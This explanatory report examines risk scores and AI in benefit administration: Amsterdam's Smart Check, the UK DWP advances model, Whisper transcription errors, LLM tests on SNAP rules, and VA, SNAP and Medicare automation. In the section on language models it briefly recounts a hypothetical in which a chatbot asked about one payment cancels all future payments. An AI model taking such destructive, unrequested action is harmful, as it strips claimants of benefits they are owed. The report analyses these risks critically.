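Nobody has reliably measured how much of the harm the model caused. The same recovery rules would still have ruined families if the score had been unbiased, though the harm would have fallen more evenly across nationalities. With proportionate repayments, a biased score would still have been discriminatory, but most of the families it flagged would have faced only a check and perhaps a modest bill.

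### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam knew about these failures when it built Smart Check. The city wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants and find problems in a larger share of those it investigated. It also wanted to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than its caseworkers, whose initial screening the score would replace.

Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that shows how each feature contributes to the result. It used 15 features, none of which explicitly recorded sex, ethnicity or any other characteristic protected by discrimination law. Applications that scored above 0.56 were sent to an investigator rather than refused automatically. The investigator could request bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. The city described the system in a public register of algorithms, and its Participatieraad, a citizen council on work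 and income, gave input on the model's design and use, according to Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024). The city also gave Lighthouse Reports code and documents on request, and ran the journalists' tests on data that privacy law prevented it from sharing.

Before using the score on anyone, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The figures Lighthouse Reports published for the original model illustrate the conflict between fairness measures.

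| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against foreigners on the first three measures and against Dutch people on the last. Judging by the figures, experts considered about 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the others worth investigating. With such different base rates, some disagreement between the measures was inevitable.

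Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of each group's applicants whom the score wrongly flagged. It reasoned that wrongful investigations do harm, so no group should bear more than its share of them, and that equal precision was mainly a matter of efficiency. The score was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Caseworkers had different biases. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and non-Dutch applicants apparently less often than Dutch ones.

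The city then reweighted the training data. Among cases labelled worth investigating, it gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less. Among the remaining cases, it did the opposite. This weakened the link the model had learned between non-Western nationality and suspicion. On past applications, the model now wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. However, the gap in precision between these two groups grew substantially. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and that gap in wrong flags also grew substantially. The city had tried to correct only the nationality bias.

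From June to August 2023 the corrected model screened all incoming applications, this time with real consequences for applicants. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with Dutch nationals more likely than others to be wrongly flagged and women 22% more likely than men. The model also failed at its main job, as the number of investigations rose and each was barely more likely to find a problem than under the old process. The city shelved the project in late November 2023. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city had found the system neither fair nor effective.

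Lighthouse Reports overstates the theorem when it argues that reducing bias on one measure is mathematically guaranteed to increase it on another. The theorem rules out equality on all the measures at once, but a more accurate score can narrow several gaps together. The theorem also does not explain why the bias reversed. A likelier explanation is that the reweighting fitted one batch of past applications and did not carry over to new applicants. The cut-off was probably too low as well, because the city had trained the model on data in which suspicious cases were far more common than in real life. Raising it would have reduced the number of investigations but might not have removed the new biases.

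The pilot also had no control group. Smart Check replaced the caseworkers' screening entirely, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. Still, Amsterdam measured Smart Check's bias, published enough for outsiders to check its work and stopped using the system. By contrast, CNAF, the French agency that pays family benefits, confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its own score for bias.

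### The UK's score for Universal Credit advances

In the UK, people who claim Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age adults, can ask for an advance on their first payment. Since May 2022 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a machine-learning model to score these requests. The National Audit Office, which audits UK central government, describes the process in *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). If a request scores above a threshold, the department pauses payment until a caseworker has examined it. Caseworkers do not see the score, and the department mixes in low-scoring requests so that they cannot assume a referral is suspicious. The department feeds the caseworkers' decisions back into the model.

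That feedback has the labelling problem described above. The department counts a flag as correct when a caseworker refuses the advance. If an honest claimant is refused because they cannot find the right document in time, the model receives another example of apparent fraud.

Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an internal analysis by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) in February 2024 found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department said publicly that the results raised no immediate concerns of discrimination, but did not publish them. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request.

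The department did publish its next assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), which covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It compares how often the model flagged each group with how often those flags were right. A ratio of 1 means a group has the same rate as the comparison group.

| Group (compared with) | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that a flag was right | DWP's reading |
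|---|---|---|---|
| Age 16–24 (35–44) | 1.67 | 1.21 | Consistent |
| Age 45–54 (35–44) | 1.35 | 0.86 | Inconsistent |
| Age 55–65 (35–44) | 2.80 | 0.58 | Inconsistent |
| Non-UK nationals (UK nationals) | 2.27 | 0.97 | Needs action |
| Couples (single claimants) | 0.83 | 0.24 | Good |
| Reported an illness (did not) | 0.37 | 0.55 | Good |

The result for people aged 55 to 65 is hard to defend on any measure. The model flagged them nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, but its flags were little more than half as likely to be right for them as for the younger group. People aged 66 and over were 49 times as likely to be flagged, but they made up only 0.1% of the data.

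The model's results by nationality show the conflict from the two-group example in a real system. Its flags were about equally reliable for UK and non-UK nationals, so it meets the standard of equal precision. But it flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often, so they were also at least 2.27 times as likely to be wrongly flagged, and the model falls far short of the standard Amsterdam chose.

The model flagged couples almost as often as single people, but its flags on couples were right only a quarter as often. The department calls this outcome good because both ratios are below 1. That reasoning is not convincing, because checking only whether each ratio is above or below 1 can miss a large disparity.

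The department could test only age, one of the nine characteristics that UK equality law protects. Too few of the people the model flagged had answered the department's optional questions about the others, such as ethnicity and disability. The figures for reported illness cannot substitute for disability figures, because some illnesses do not meet the legal definition of a disability.

In August 2026 the IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, closed its inquiry into the model. *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) records that the department had shown the IMA, in confidence, that the model does not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. That rules out the practice that the Dutch authority condemned, but it does not explain why the model flags foreigners more than twice as often. Other features may be standing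 in for nationality.

The department argues that it has to act against fraud, and that demanding full evidence from everyone would inconvenience far more honest people. It also says fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a group may have a high rate of flags because people pose as its members. An employee always makes the final decision, and honest claimants whom the model flags wait a median of one extra day. According to *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, by the campaign group Foxglove, the then head of Universal Credit made the argument more bluntly, saying "You have to have bias to catch fraudsters."

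A fraud-risk score that flagged every group at the same rate would ignore real differences in risk. But those differences do not justify flagging a group more often when flags on that group are less often right.

The department also says that the model is about three times as good at finding fraud as a random check. It compared the model's flags with a sample made up half of high-scoring and half of low-scoring requests. A raw comparison with such a sample could show at most a twofold advantage, so the department presumably reweighted the sample to resemble ordinary requests. Even with a threefold advantage, most flags would be wrong if fraud is rare. The department estimates that fraud and error account for between nothing and £60 million of the £0.8 billion paid in advances. If 7.5% of requests were fraudulent, the top of that range, about 22% of flags would be correct. This figure is rough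 because it treats fraud's share of the money as its share of requests.

The savings are small too. Schofield (2025), the department's most senior official, told MPs in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then refused. That is at most about £700 a request. The National Audit Office puts the saving at £4.4 million, and the department cannot say what the model costs to run. Schofield credits the department's wider controls with preventing much more fraud, but the department does not check a random sample of requests to measure how common advances fraud is, so it is hard to tell how much of that prevention is due to the model.

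### Choosing whose claim to review

The next use of scores in Universal Credit could affect many more people. Under the Targeted Case Review programme, staff review existing claims, ask for evidence and interview the claimant. Until recently the department chose these claims using rules drawn from data analysis, plus some at random. In November 2026 it was testing an AI model to help choose them, according to International Business Times UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews, Raising Concerns Over Transparency* (2026). The department defends the model by saying that it only helps to pick claims and that staff make every decision. Researchers warn that the model could disadvantage some claimants.

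A few weeks earlier, an MP had asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, and with what results for each protected group. The department replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no figures by group. The reply is consistent with the advances model and the November test, because both send cases to staff for review without opening a fraud investigation. The distinction may not matter much to a claimant who has to produce the documents.

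A review can itself be a heavy burden. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a 64-year-old woman in Bristol whose claim the department has reviewed repeatedly since August 2024. She attempted suicide during the first review, and the department began another less than three months after it ended, although it is supposed to wait six months. The latest review began on 12 November 2026, the month of the reported test. The case is not evidence about the new model, because we don't know how the department selected her claim. But it shows why a human decision at the end is an incomplete safeguard, since much of the harm came from being reviewed.

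Her case also shows how crude a label can be. The first review ended with a demand for nearly £2,000, which a training set would probably record as a successful flag. But a complaints body later found that the department had given her wrong advice about service charges, one of the matters under review.

Unlike Amsterdam, the department already reviews some claims at random, so it can estimate how common errors are in each group without relying on earlier suspicions, and it can count the wrong claims the model misses. It could use those reviews to test the new model before expanding it. But it cannot use them to detect a disparity by ethnicity or disability unless enough claimants say which group they belong to, and in the advances assessment too few had.

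## How reliable are language models at this kind of casework?

A language model can explain a rule or draft a decision, while a risk score can only rank claims, so an agency could give a language model much more of a caseworker's job. Some agencies already use them on live claims, but test results are easier to interpret than results from live claims because experts have settled the right answers in advance.

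Asmelash Teka Hadgu and Timnit Gebru of the Distributed AI Research Institute argue in Scientific American's *Replacing Federal Workers with Chatbots Would Be a Dystopian Nightmare* (2025) that replacing federal staff with chatbots would be catastrophic. They imagine someone calling the Social Security Administration to ask about a July payment and a chatbot canceling all future payments.

Hadgu and Gebru argue that transcribing speech is much better defined than deciding a claim, because the right answer is whatever the speaker said. Recent general-purpose systems sometimes invent text even when transcribing, so the two researchers see no reason to trust them with work that needs judgment. They blame the systems' design for the invented text. OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, matches sounds to text and also predicts which words are likely to come next, and OpenAI trained it on a huge,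 messy collection of recordings. As a result, it can produce a fluent sentence instead of an accurate one. Fluent inventions don't alert the reader to a mistake the way older recognisers' misspelled or misheard words did.

### The Whisper study and newer speech systems

*Careless Whisper*, a 2024 study by Allison Koenecke and colleagues, used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research archive that includes recordings of people with the language disorder aphasia. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio, according to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026). Koenecke's team judged 38% of these inventions harmful, for example because they described violence or implied false authority. In one case that Hadgu and Gebru quote, a speaker said that a boy was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper added a "terror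 knife" and several killings. In another, it described two girls and a lady as Black, although the speaker had not mentioned race.

A 1% risk per clip builds up over a long recording. If an interview consisted of 100 such clips and inventions occurred at random, the chance of at least one would be 63%. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) notes that inventions are not random, since Koenecke's team found more of them in recordings with long pauses. A claimant whose illness slows their speech would therefore probably get a worse transcript than other people.

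Much of the later research uses recordings with no speech, so any text the model produces is invented. The same paper cites a 2025 test in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of such recordings. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured a rate of 86.88% for the same model on a different set, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the recordings. They then cut the rate to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal signals. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) describes another fix that removed over 80% of these inventions without making the model worse at recognising speech.

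Newer systems also invent text. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on recognising whispered speech, tested several of them on files of pure noise. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR produced text for 25.2% of the files and FunASR for 29.3%. The paper's own model, which is trained to detect when a signal is too uncertain to transcribe, produced text for 4.5%. These rates are not comparable with Koenecke's 1%, because those clips contained speech. The fixes suggest that engineers can greatly reduce the problem, but an agency that wants to transcribe interviews would have to test its system on recordings of its own claimants.

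*Calm-Whisper* also argues that the inventions are less dangerous than claimed, because reviewers can recognise and filter out most of those that occur within speech. That seems right for the terror knife, but less convincing for a single wrong word about someone's race or a wrong date for the start of an illness, which a reviewer would probably catch only by listening to the recording.

### Consistency and guessing

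Hadgu and Gebru's argument is weakest where it generalizes from transcription to all other tasks. Their prediction that "a tool that supposedly does everything won't be able to do anything well" has failed. General-purpose models have since reached gold-medal level at the world finals of a university programming contest and contributed to computer-checked work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. Their narrower worry, that capable systems make basic mistakes without warning, has proved more accurate.

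Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google measured those basic mistakes in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026). They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions into families of four close variants and tested 18 models. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and variants.

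Part of that fall is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The same applies to casework, where one decision may depend on a dozen facts. At 97% accuracy per fact, the model would get all 12 right in about 69% of claims.

But the 97% figure does not measure a model's accuracy on claims. Kelly and colleagues kept only question types that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once, so the test is harder than a random sample of easy questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Models might therefore also struggle to read scanned forms and photographs, though counting mugs is a different skill from reading a payslip.

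The firm Artificial Analysis tests whether a model admits that it does not know a fact. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original test, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly, and is the share of those on which it guessed instead of declining. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that in November GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of those questions and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol on 55%, both at the setting that allows the most reasoning. Astra got more of the questions right than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2, so a model that knows a lot may still guess often. An agency choosing a model should therefore check both how many questions it answers correctly and how often it guesses when it does not know.

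The rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of those it doesn't answer correctly, though it is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are false. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and has a rate of 59%. It answers about 24 of the other 40 wrongly and declines 16. A second model answers only 40 correctly but has a rate of 10%, so it answers 6 wrongly and declines 54. The second model answers fewer questions correctly, but it would be safer for telling claimants about deadlines, provided that staff were available to answer the questions it declined.

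This test measures what a model can recall, whereas a claims system can give the model the rules and the claimant's documents, so the test does not give an error rate for benefit decisions either. In October, Artificial Analysis also removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores even though the models had not changed. Measuring the error rate for benefit decisions would require a representative sample of real claims, with the evidence officials had and the correct outcome under the law for each claim.

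### Tests on food-assistance rules

Researchers have tested models on tasks closer to casework using the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main US food-assistance programme. SNAP's rules are a demanding test because states, and in some places counties, run the programme differently. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) contains 459 scenarios covering all 50 states, Guam and the Virgin Islands. The firm scores models on 230 of these. For each one, policy experts approved a list of criteria that a reliable answer should meet, and a model's score is the share of criteria it meets.

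On 12 October 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 76.9%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 74.9%. Newer models did not always score higher. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 70.6%, below Opus 5, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59.3%, below the older GPT-5.6 Sol at 66.5%. An agency that upgrades its model therefore cannot assume that its answers about benefits will improve, and should repeat its tests.

An answer can miss a grading criterion without being wrong, so the best score in June, 71.7%, does not support Vals AI's conclusion that people still get incorrect answers nearly 30% of the time. One sample question asks how long leftover benefits stay on a Missouri resident's payment card after their eligibility ends. The experts wanted the answer to warn that thieves target large balances and to state that Missouri removes benefits 274 days after issuing them, whether or not the person uses the card.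 The published answer described both methods of removing benefits that federal rules allow, but did not say which one Missouri uses, and advised spending each deposit within nine months. Someone who followed that advice would be fine. An answer could also meet six of seven criteria and still get a crucial deadline wrong.

An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, applies the marking criteria, and its marks matched those of human experts on 80.6% of a sample of 124. Where they differed, the model's marks were usually stricter, so the scores are probably somewhat too low.

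Vals AI also tested how much searching the web and asking the client follow-up questions help a model. It first published the test in June and later revised it, and the two versions produced quite different results.

| What the model could do | Average score, first version | Average score, revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Answer once, without searching | 42.9% | 28.2% |
| Search the web | 49.5% | 32.7% |
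| Ask follow-up questions | 50.0% | 52.7% |
| Both | 56.3% | 58.4% |

Follow-up questions added about 7 points in the first version and 24.5 in the revised one. The combination worked best in both, which makes sense, because a model cannot apply an income rule correctly without knowing the income. Follow-up questions would probably help less with real claimants, who forget things, misunderstand questions and lose payslips. In these tests, another AI model played the client and kept to its assigned facts almost perfectly.

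The experts found three common kinds of mistake. Models did badly when the answer depended on a local office's procedure, such as how to reschedule a missed interview. They also struggled with recent changes in the law, notably on immigrants' eligibility, and with questions that combined several rules, such as who counts as part of the household and which expenses a self-employed person can deduct. Average scores were lowest on refusals of benefits, at 41.2%, and fraud, at 41.5%. Claimants would need help most with these topics, but the scores come from only three questions on refusals and six on fraud.

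Some wrong answers would do harm that no agency could see. In *AI models are getting dramatically better at complex policy questions*, Guarino tested models on whether someone with $10,000 in the bank can get SNAP, which depends on the state. Someone who wrongly hears "no" may give up before speaking to an official, so the agency never gets a chance to decide the claim correctly.

### How the models compare with people

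These scores don't show whether people would do better, but *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial comparison. Its 770 multiple-choice questions about California's programme draw on records of common SNAP errors, and two experts checked each answer. The questions are typically difficult because the right answer changes with one fact about the client. For example, an older person can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, but a working-age adult without a disability cannot.

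A chatbot from Nava, a company that develops tools for public services, answered 85% of the study's questions correctly. On the sets of 45 questions the researchers gave caseworkers, its accuracy ranged from 76% to 82%. The 31 caseworkers who had no chatbot suggestions averaged 49%, compared with the 20% to 25% expected from random guessing.

This does not show that the chatbot is better than the officials who decide claims. The caseworkers came from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles that help people apply, and they have to cover many programmes besides SNAP. The researchers gave them hard multiple-choice questions and asked them not to look anything up. Still, the result is a useful corrective to Hadgu and Gebru, who compare AI with "expert federal workers" but give no error rate for those workers. Human advice on complicated rules can be poor, and an agency should measure how reliable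 it is before deciding whether a chatbot is reliable enough.

Older results look much worse. *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (2025) tested whether a model could question a person and work out which of several overlapping benefits they qualified for. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 35.7 out of 100 on F1, which combines precision with the share of true entitlements that the model finds. If *p* is precision and *s* is that share,

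F1 = 2 × *p* × *s* / (*p* + *s*).

A model with 35.7% on both would get that score. Invented information was a frequent problem. GPT-4o is now several generations old, so the figure mainly shows how hard the task was in early 2025.

Researchers at Georgetown University used the same model, GPT-4o, in four experiments on turning SNAP and Medicaid policy into plain summaries, structured outlines and software code, according to Digital Government Hub. In one experiment, they gave the model official policy documents from seven states and scored its answers for accuracy, completeness and relevance, according to Beeck Center's *The Digital Benefits Network and Massive Data Institute Experiment with AI*. The researchers published their prompts and scoring guides, so an agency could repeat the work with a current model. This would be worth doing because a mistake in code affects every claim the code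 processes, while a bad chatbot answer misleads one person.

All these tests leave out a large part of casework because they present the client's circumstances in tidy sentences or through a cooperative simulated client. None gives a model a real claimant's file, where two doctors may disagree, a page may be missing and the decisive fact may be in a handwritten note. Performance on SNAP questions is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would handle disability claims, where establishing the facts is often harder than knowing the rule.

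### What source text, quotations and fixed rules can repair

Developers can reduce these errors by giving a model the relevant documents instead of relying on its memory. A common method is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the model's instructions. This should help with recent changes in the law and with local procedures if the agency keeps the collection up to date. Open web search is a poor substitute because some of the necessary rules are not public, such as Missouri's internal policy memos, which are behind a password. Vals AI recommends chatbots that draw on agencies' own manuals and cover a single state or one stage of the process, but it leaves it to future research to measure how much better models do with trusted official documents.

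Even when the text is supplied, the search may miss the right passage or the model may misapply it. A model could read the rule on medical travel and still allow the deduction for a healthy 40-year-old.

An agency can also require the model to quote the passage behind each statement. Ordinary software can then check that the quotation appears word for word in the source, which catches invented rules and medical findings. The check cannot catch an exception on the next page, a finding the model left out, or an error in the source itself. If a speech recogniser has put a false sentence into an interview transcript, a summary can quote that sentence exactly and pass, so an agency should keep the recording as well as the transcript.

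For calculations, the model can extract the facts and a fixed-rule system can do the arithmetic. The 2025 paper on overlapping benefits proposes a version of this in which the model first turns the policy into program code, and the code determines which facts to ask for. The result is as consistent and traceable as that of any fixed-rule system. If the income is missing, the program can stop and request it, whereas a language model might guess.

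This does not protect against a wrong rule, as Robodebt showed, or against wrong inputs. Suppose a benefit pays $600 a month minus 30% of monthly income, and a claimant's payslip shows $400 "bi-weekly", meaning every two weeks. That makes 26 payments a year, or about $867 a month, so the benefit should be $340. If the model records the pay as twice a month, the program will correctly deduct 30% of $800 and set the benefit at $360. After a year, the agency could demand $240 back from a claimant who reported everything honestly.

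## What happens where AI is used on benefit claims today?

In the United States, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses AI to gather evidence for disability claims, several states use it to look for payment errors in food assistance, and Medicare contractors use it to screen requests for treatment. Officials in all three programmes say that a person makes every decision to refuse a claim or request. The figures they publish mostly cover speed and money, so it is hard to tell how often claimants get the wrong decision.

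### How VA uses AI on disability claims

VA paid more than $195 billion in disability compensation to over 6.9 million veterans and family members in fiscal 2025, according to GAO. Veterans must usually show that they have a current condition linked to their military service, and the evidence may be spread across service records, VA hospital files and private doctors' notes. The PACT Act of 2022, which extended benefits to veterans exposed to toxic substances, called on VA to adopt automated tools to support decisions on claims.

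VA's main tool, Automated Decision Support, uses machine learning for some of the early information retrieval. The tool is not meant to replace trained claims processors, according to VA's inventory of AI uses, which Government Executive (2026) cited in its report on an April congressional hearing. The inventory lists 28 AI uses for benefits processing, most of them not yet deployed.

Collecting evidence is the obvious step to automate because it takes up so much of a claim's time. About 80% of VA's 600,000 pending claims were still at that stage when a House subcommittee discussed the backlog, according to FedScoop. Paul Shute, formerly VA's director of benefits automation, told The War Horse that gathering and digesting evidence accounted for about 86% of the time a claim was pending. For a claim that takes 100 days, halving that time would save 43 days, while making the final decision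 instantly would save at most 14.

Robert Orifici, VA's acting deputy chief information officer, told the subcommittee that a trained employee decides every disability claim. Shute also said that the tool does not set a veteran's disability rating.

VA has automated more of the work on payments to veterans' survivors. According to Task & Purpose, a tool reads documents such as death certificates, applies fixed rules to reach a decision and, if it grants the claim, writes the letter to the family. The department's inspector general found that the tool had approved some claims improperly. Scott Hope of the charity Disabled American Veterans still supports the automation because it is faster and follows rules, but he wants human oversight strong enough to spot errors. Orifici's assurance covered only disability claims, so it does not apply to these payments.

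### Measured errors in veterans' claims

VA employees say the tool for disability claims makes mistakes that can lead to wrong decisions and delay or deny benefits. Hogan (2026) reports their accounts in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*, an investigation for the Howard Center for Investigative Journalism published by Military Times. Employees who use a tool every day are well placed to describe how it fails, but they are less reliable on how often it fails, because people notice and remember the cases that went wrong.

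The VA inspector general's *Improvements Needed for VBA’s Claims Automation Project* (2023) measured the errors of an earlier tool, which VA introduced in December 2021 for high blood pressure claims. The software copied readings and related data from VA treatment records into a summary sheet, which an employee used to decide the claim. A note on the sheet warned that the system did not check every source of relevant medical information, so the employee still had to search the rest of the file. Auditors found deficiencies in 37% of a first sample of 30 sheets and 57% of a second. These deficiencies led to wrong decisions in more than a quarter of the 60 claims.

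Despite the warning and the human check, staff made the wrong decision in about 16 of the 28 cases with deficient sheets. They reached the right result in the other 12 or so. The figures cover only one condition and an early tool. The sample is also small, so even if the auditors chose the claims at random, the true rate of wrong decisions could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 39%. The samples included no claims processed without the tool, so they can't show whether it made decisions worse.

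A more recent audit found errors on a much larger scale. Barrett (2026), in *Errors in disability cases for ‘painful scars’ resulted in overpayment*, reports that VA made at least one error in each of 17,900 disability cases between June 2024 and May 2025. The finding does not link these errors to automation. Misapplied rating rules seem a likelier cause, because the errors led to overpayments, whereas a tool that overlooks evidence would tend to cause refusals and low ratings.

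### Are VA's errors due to the tool or to pressure on staff?

Hogan's headline links the rise in errors to automation. In *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes*, Katz (2026) links inaccurate decisions, denials and long appeals to the pressure to finish claims quickly. Watchdogs at the House hearing were also worried about staffing. Both explanations are plausible but hard to separate, because one problem makes the other worse.

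Suppose the software's summary sheet misses relevant evidence in 20% of files. Staff who have time to search the file find the missing evidence in four out of five of those cases, so they decide 4% of claims on incomplete evidence. If managers then raise the daily target and hurried staff find the missing evidence only half the time, that share rises to 10%. The software has not changed, but an employee could truthfully trace every one of these errors to something it missed.

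Comparing claims processed with and without the tool would be misleading if VA uses it mainly on simpler conditions. For a fairer test, VA would randomly assign eligible claims to be processed with or without the tool, under the same production targets, and have reviewers check the results without knowing which claims had used it. To detect a rise in the error rate from 10% to 12%, VA would need about 3,800 claims in each group, a small fraction of its backlog. The experiment would also show whether veterans with valid claims get correct awards sooner, which is the main argument for the tool.

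### What the food-assistance error rate counts

SNAP, the food-assistance programme, already has a national measure of accuracy, but people often misunderstand it. The payment error rate was 10.62% in fiscal 2025, according to Blake, in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. Officials recheck a sample of cases, ignore errors below a small dollar threshold and calculate

payment error rate = (overpayments + underpayments) / total benefits paid.

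Suppose two households are each entitled to $400 a month, and the state pays one $480 and the other $320. It has paid the $800 it owed in total, but its errors add up to $160, an error rate of 20%. A rate of 10.62% therefore does not mean the programme overspends by 10.62%.

Most errors are unintentional, so 10.62% is not the share of the money that goes to fraudsters either. A caseworker who mistypes someone's rent can cause an error just as easily as a recipient who forgets to report a pay rise.

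The error rate does not include wrongful refusals, which the Department of Agriculture measures separately. If the state wrongly refuses a third household entitled to $400, the rate is still 20%. A state can therefore improve its rate while eligible families go without food assistance.

### Why states may demand more proof

President Trump's 2025 tax and spending law gave states a strong reason to reduce their SNAP error rates. The federal government had always paid the full cost of SNAP benefits. Under the law, most states with an error rate of at least 6% will eventually have to pay part of that cost. Their share is 5% if the rate is below 8%, 10% if it is between 8% and 10%, and 15% above that. Based on the 2025 figures, 35 states could have to contribute, according to a Brookings analysis that Blake cites.

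A small change in the rate can therefore be worth a lot of money. Suppose a state pays $1 billion a year in benefits and has the national error rate. It starts asking for more documents, and some households lose their benefits because they cannot produce them. Those households had been receiving $50 million a year, $20 million of it overpaid and $30 million correctly paid.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
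| Benefits paid | $1,000 million | $950 million |
| Payment errors | $106.2 million | $86.2 million |
| Error rate | 10.62% | 9.07% |
| State's share of the cost | $150 million (15%) | $95 million (10%) |

The state saves $55 million and reports better accuracy, but eligible people have lost $30 million. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. An official who asks for one more payslip may only want to get the amount right, and some of the people who don't send it were never eligible. But the state has little reason to find out how many of them were eligible, because it is saving money.

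### State tools that look for SNAP errors

AI could reduce errors without this harm if staff used it to correct the benefit amount, including when a household gets too little. It could also flag more cases that end in a demand for documents. How states use the tools matters more here than the type of model.

Michigan's tool, MiCARA, combines AI with fixed rules to look for mistakes and inconsistencies before the state approves a case. It carried out 17,500 reviews in three months and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors, according to state figures reported by Blake. That averages about $8.57 a review, which could mean a few large errors or many small ones. The state has not disclosed how often the tool flags a case incorrectly. In response to concerns, the state says an eligibility specialist remains responsible for every eligibility decision.

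Nevada spent about $1 million on a system from the software company SAS that gives potential errors a risk score so that staff can check the most likely ones first. SAS reported that the system helped caseworkers find $130,000 a month in overpayments in its first two months. At that rate, the overpayments found would exceed the purchase price in about eight months. The effect on the error rate could still be small. A state that paid $100 million a month at the national error rate would make about $10.6 million in errors a month, and $130,000 is just over 1% of that.

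Nevada says the system has not led to wrongful denials or delayed anyone's benefits. That would be reassuring if the state had rechecked a random sample of the flagged applications that were refused, and of those that ended because the household stopped replying. Without such checks, it may mean only that nobody has complained successfully. In Robodebt's pilot, about 60% of people did not respond, and the case of a SNAP applicant who gives up after a third request for documents might not be counted as an error.

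Other states are going ahead. West Virginia has spent nearly $900,000 on the same SAS technology and expects it to be fully working by early 2027. Florida's legislature approved $4 million for machine learning to reduce errors. Seven of Florida's members of Congress accepted that the state had to act on its budget, but objected to spending the money on what they called "relatively unproven" technology.

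### How Medicare pays WISeR contractors

Companies that sell error-detection software to states get paid whether or not a household loses its benefits. In a new programme within Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people and some disabled people, contractors earn money when they refuse a request.

Doctors have traditionally been able to provide most treatments under Original Medicare, the version run directly by the government, without advance approval. On 1 January 2026, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR) introduced advance approval in six states for 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain, some nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. About 6.4 million people in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington could be affected, according to Terzo (2026), in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s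 New AI Review*. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, has hired a different technology company for each state and plans to continue the model until the end of 2031.

A doctor who wants advance approval sends the company a request and supporting records. The software may approve the request but not refuse it, according to *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* by Virtix Health, the contractor for Washington state. A licensed clinician must review every refusal. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician. Doctors can also treat the patient without advance approval, but Medicare then reviews the claim before it pays. Neither doctors nor patients can opt out of the programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate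 Service Reduction (WISeR) Model*.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* explains how CMS pays contractors. They get nothing for an approval. For a refusal that stands, CMS calculates the payment by taking the average amount Medicare spends on that service in the region, then applying a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the contractor's accuracy and speed. Terzo puts the contractor's share at up to 20% of the savings.

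Ignoring the discount, a contractor paid at the 20% rate earns $200 for refusing a treatment that would cost Medicare $1,000. Poor quality scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%, according to records obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. A contractor with the worst scores would therefore still earn $180 for the refusal, compared with nothing for approving the request.

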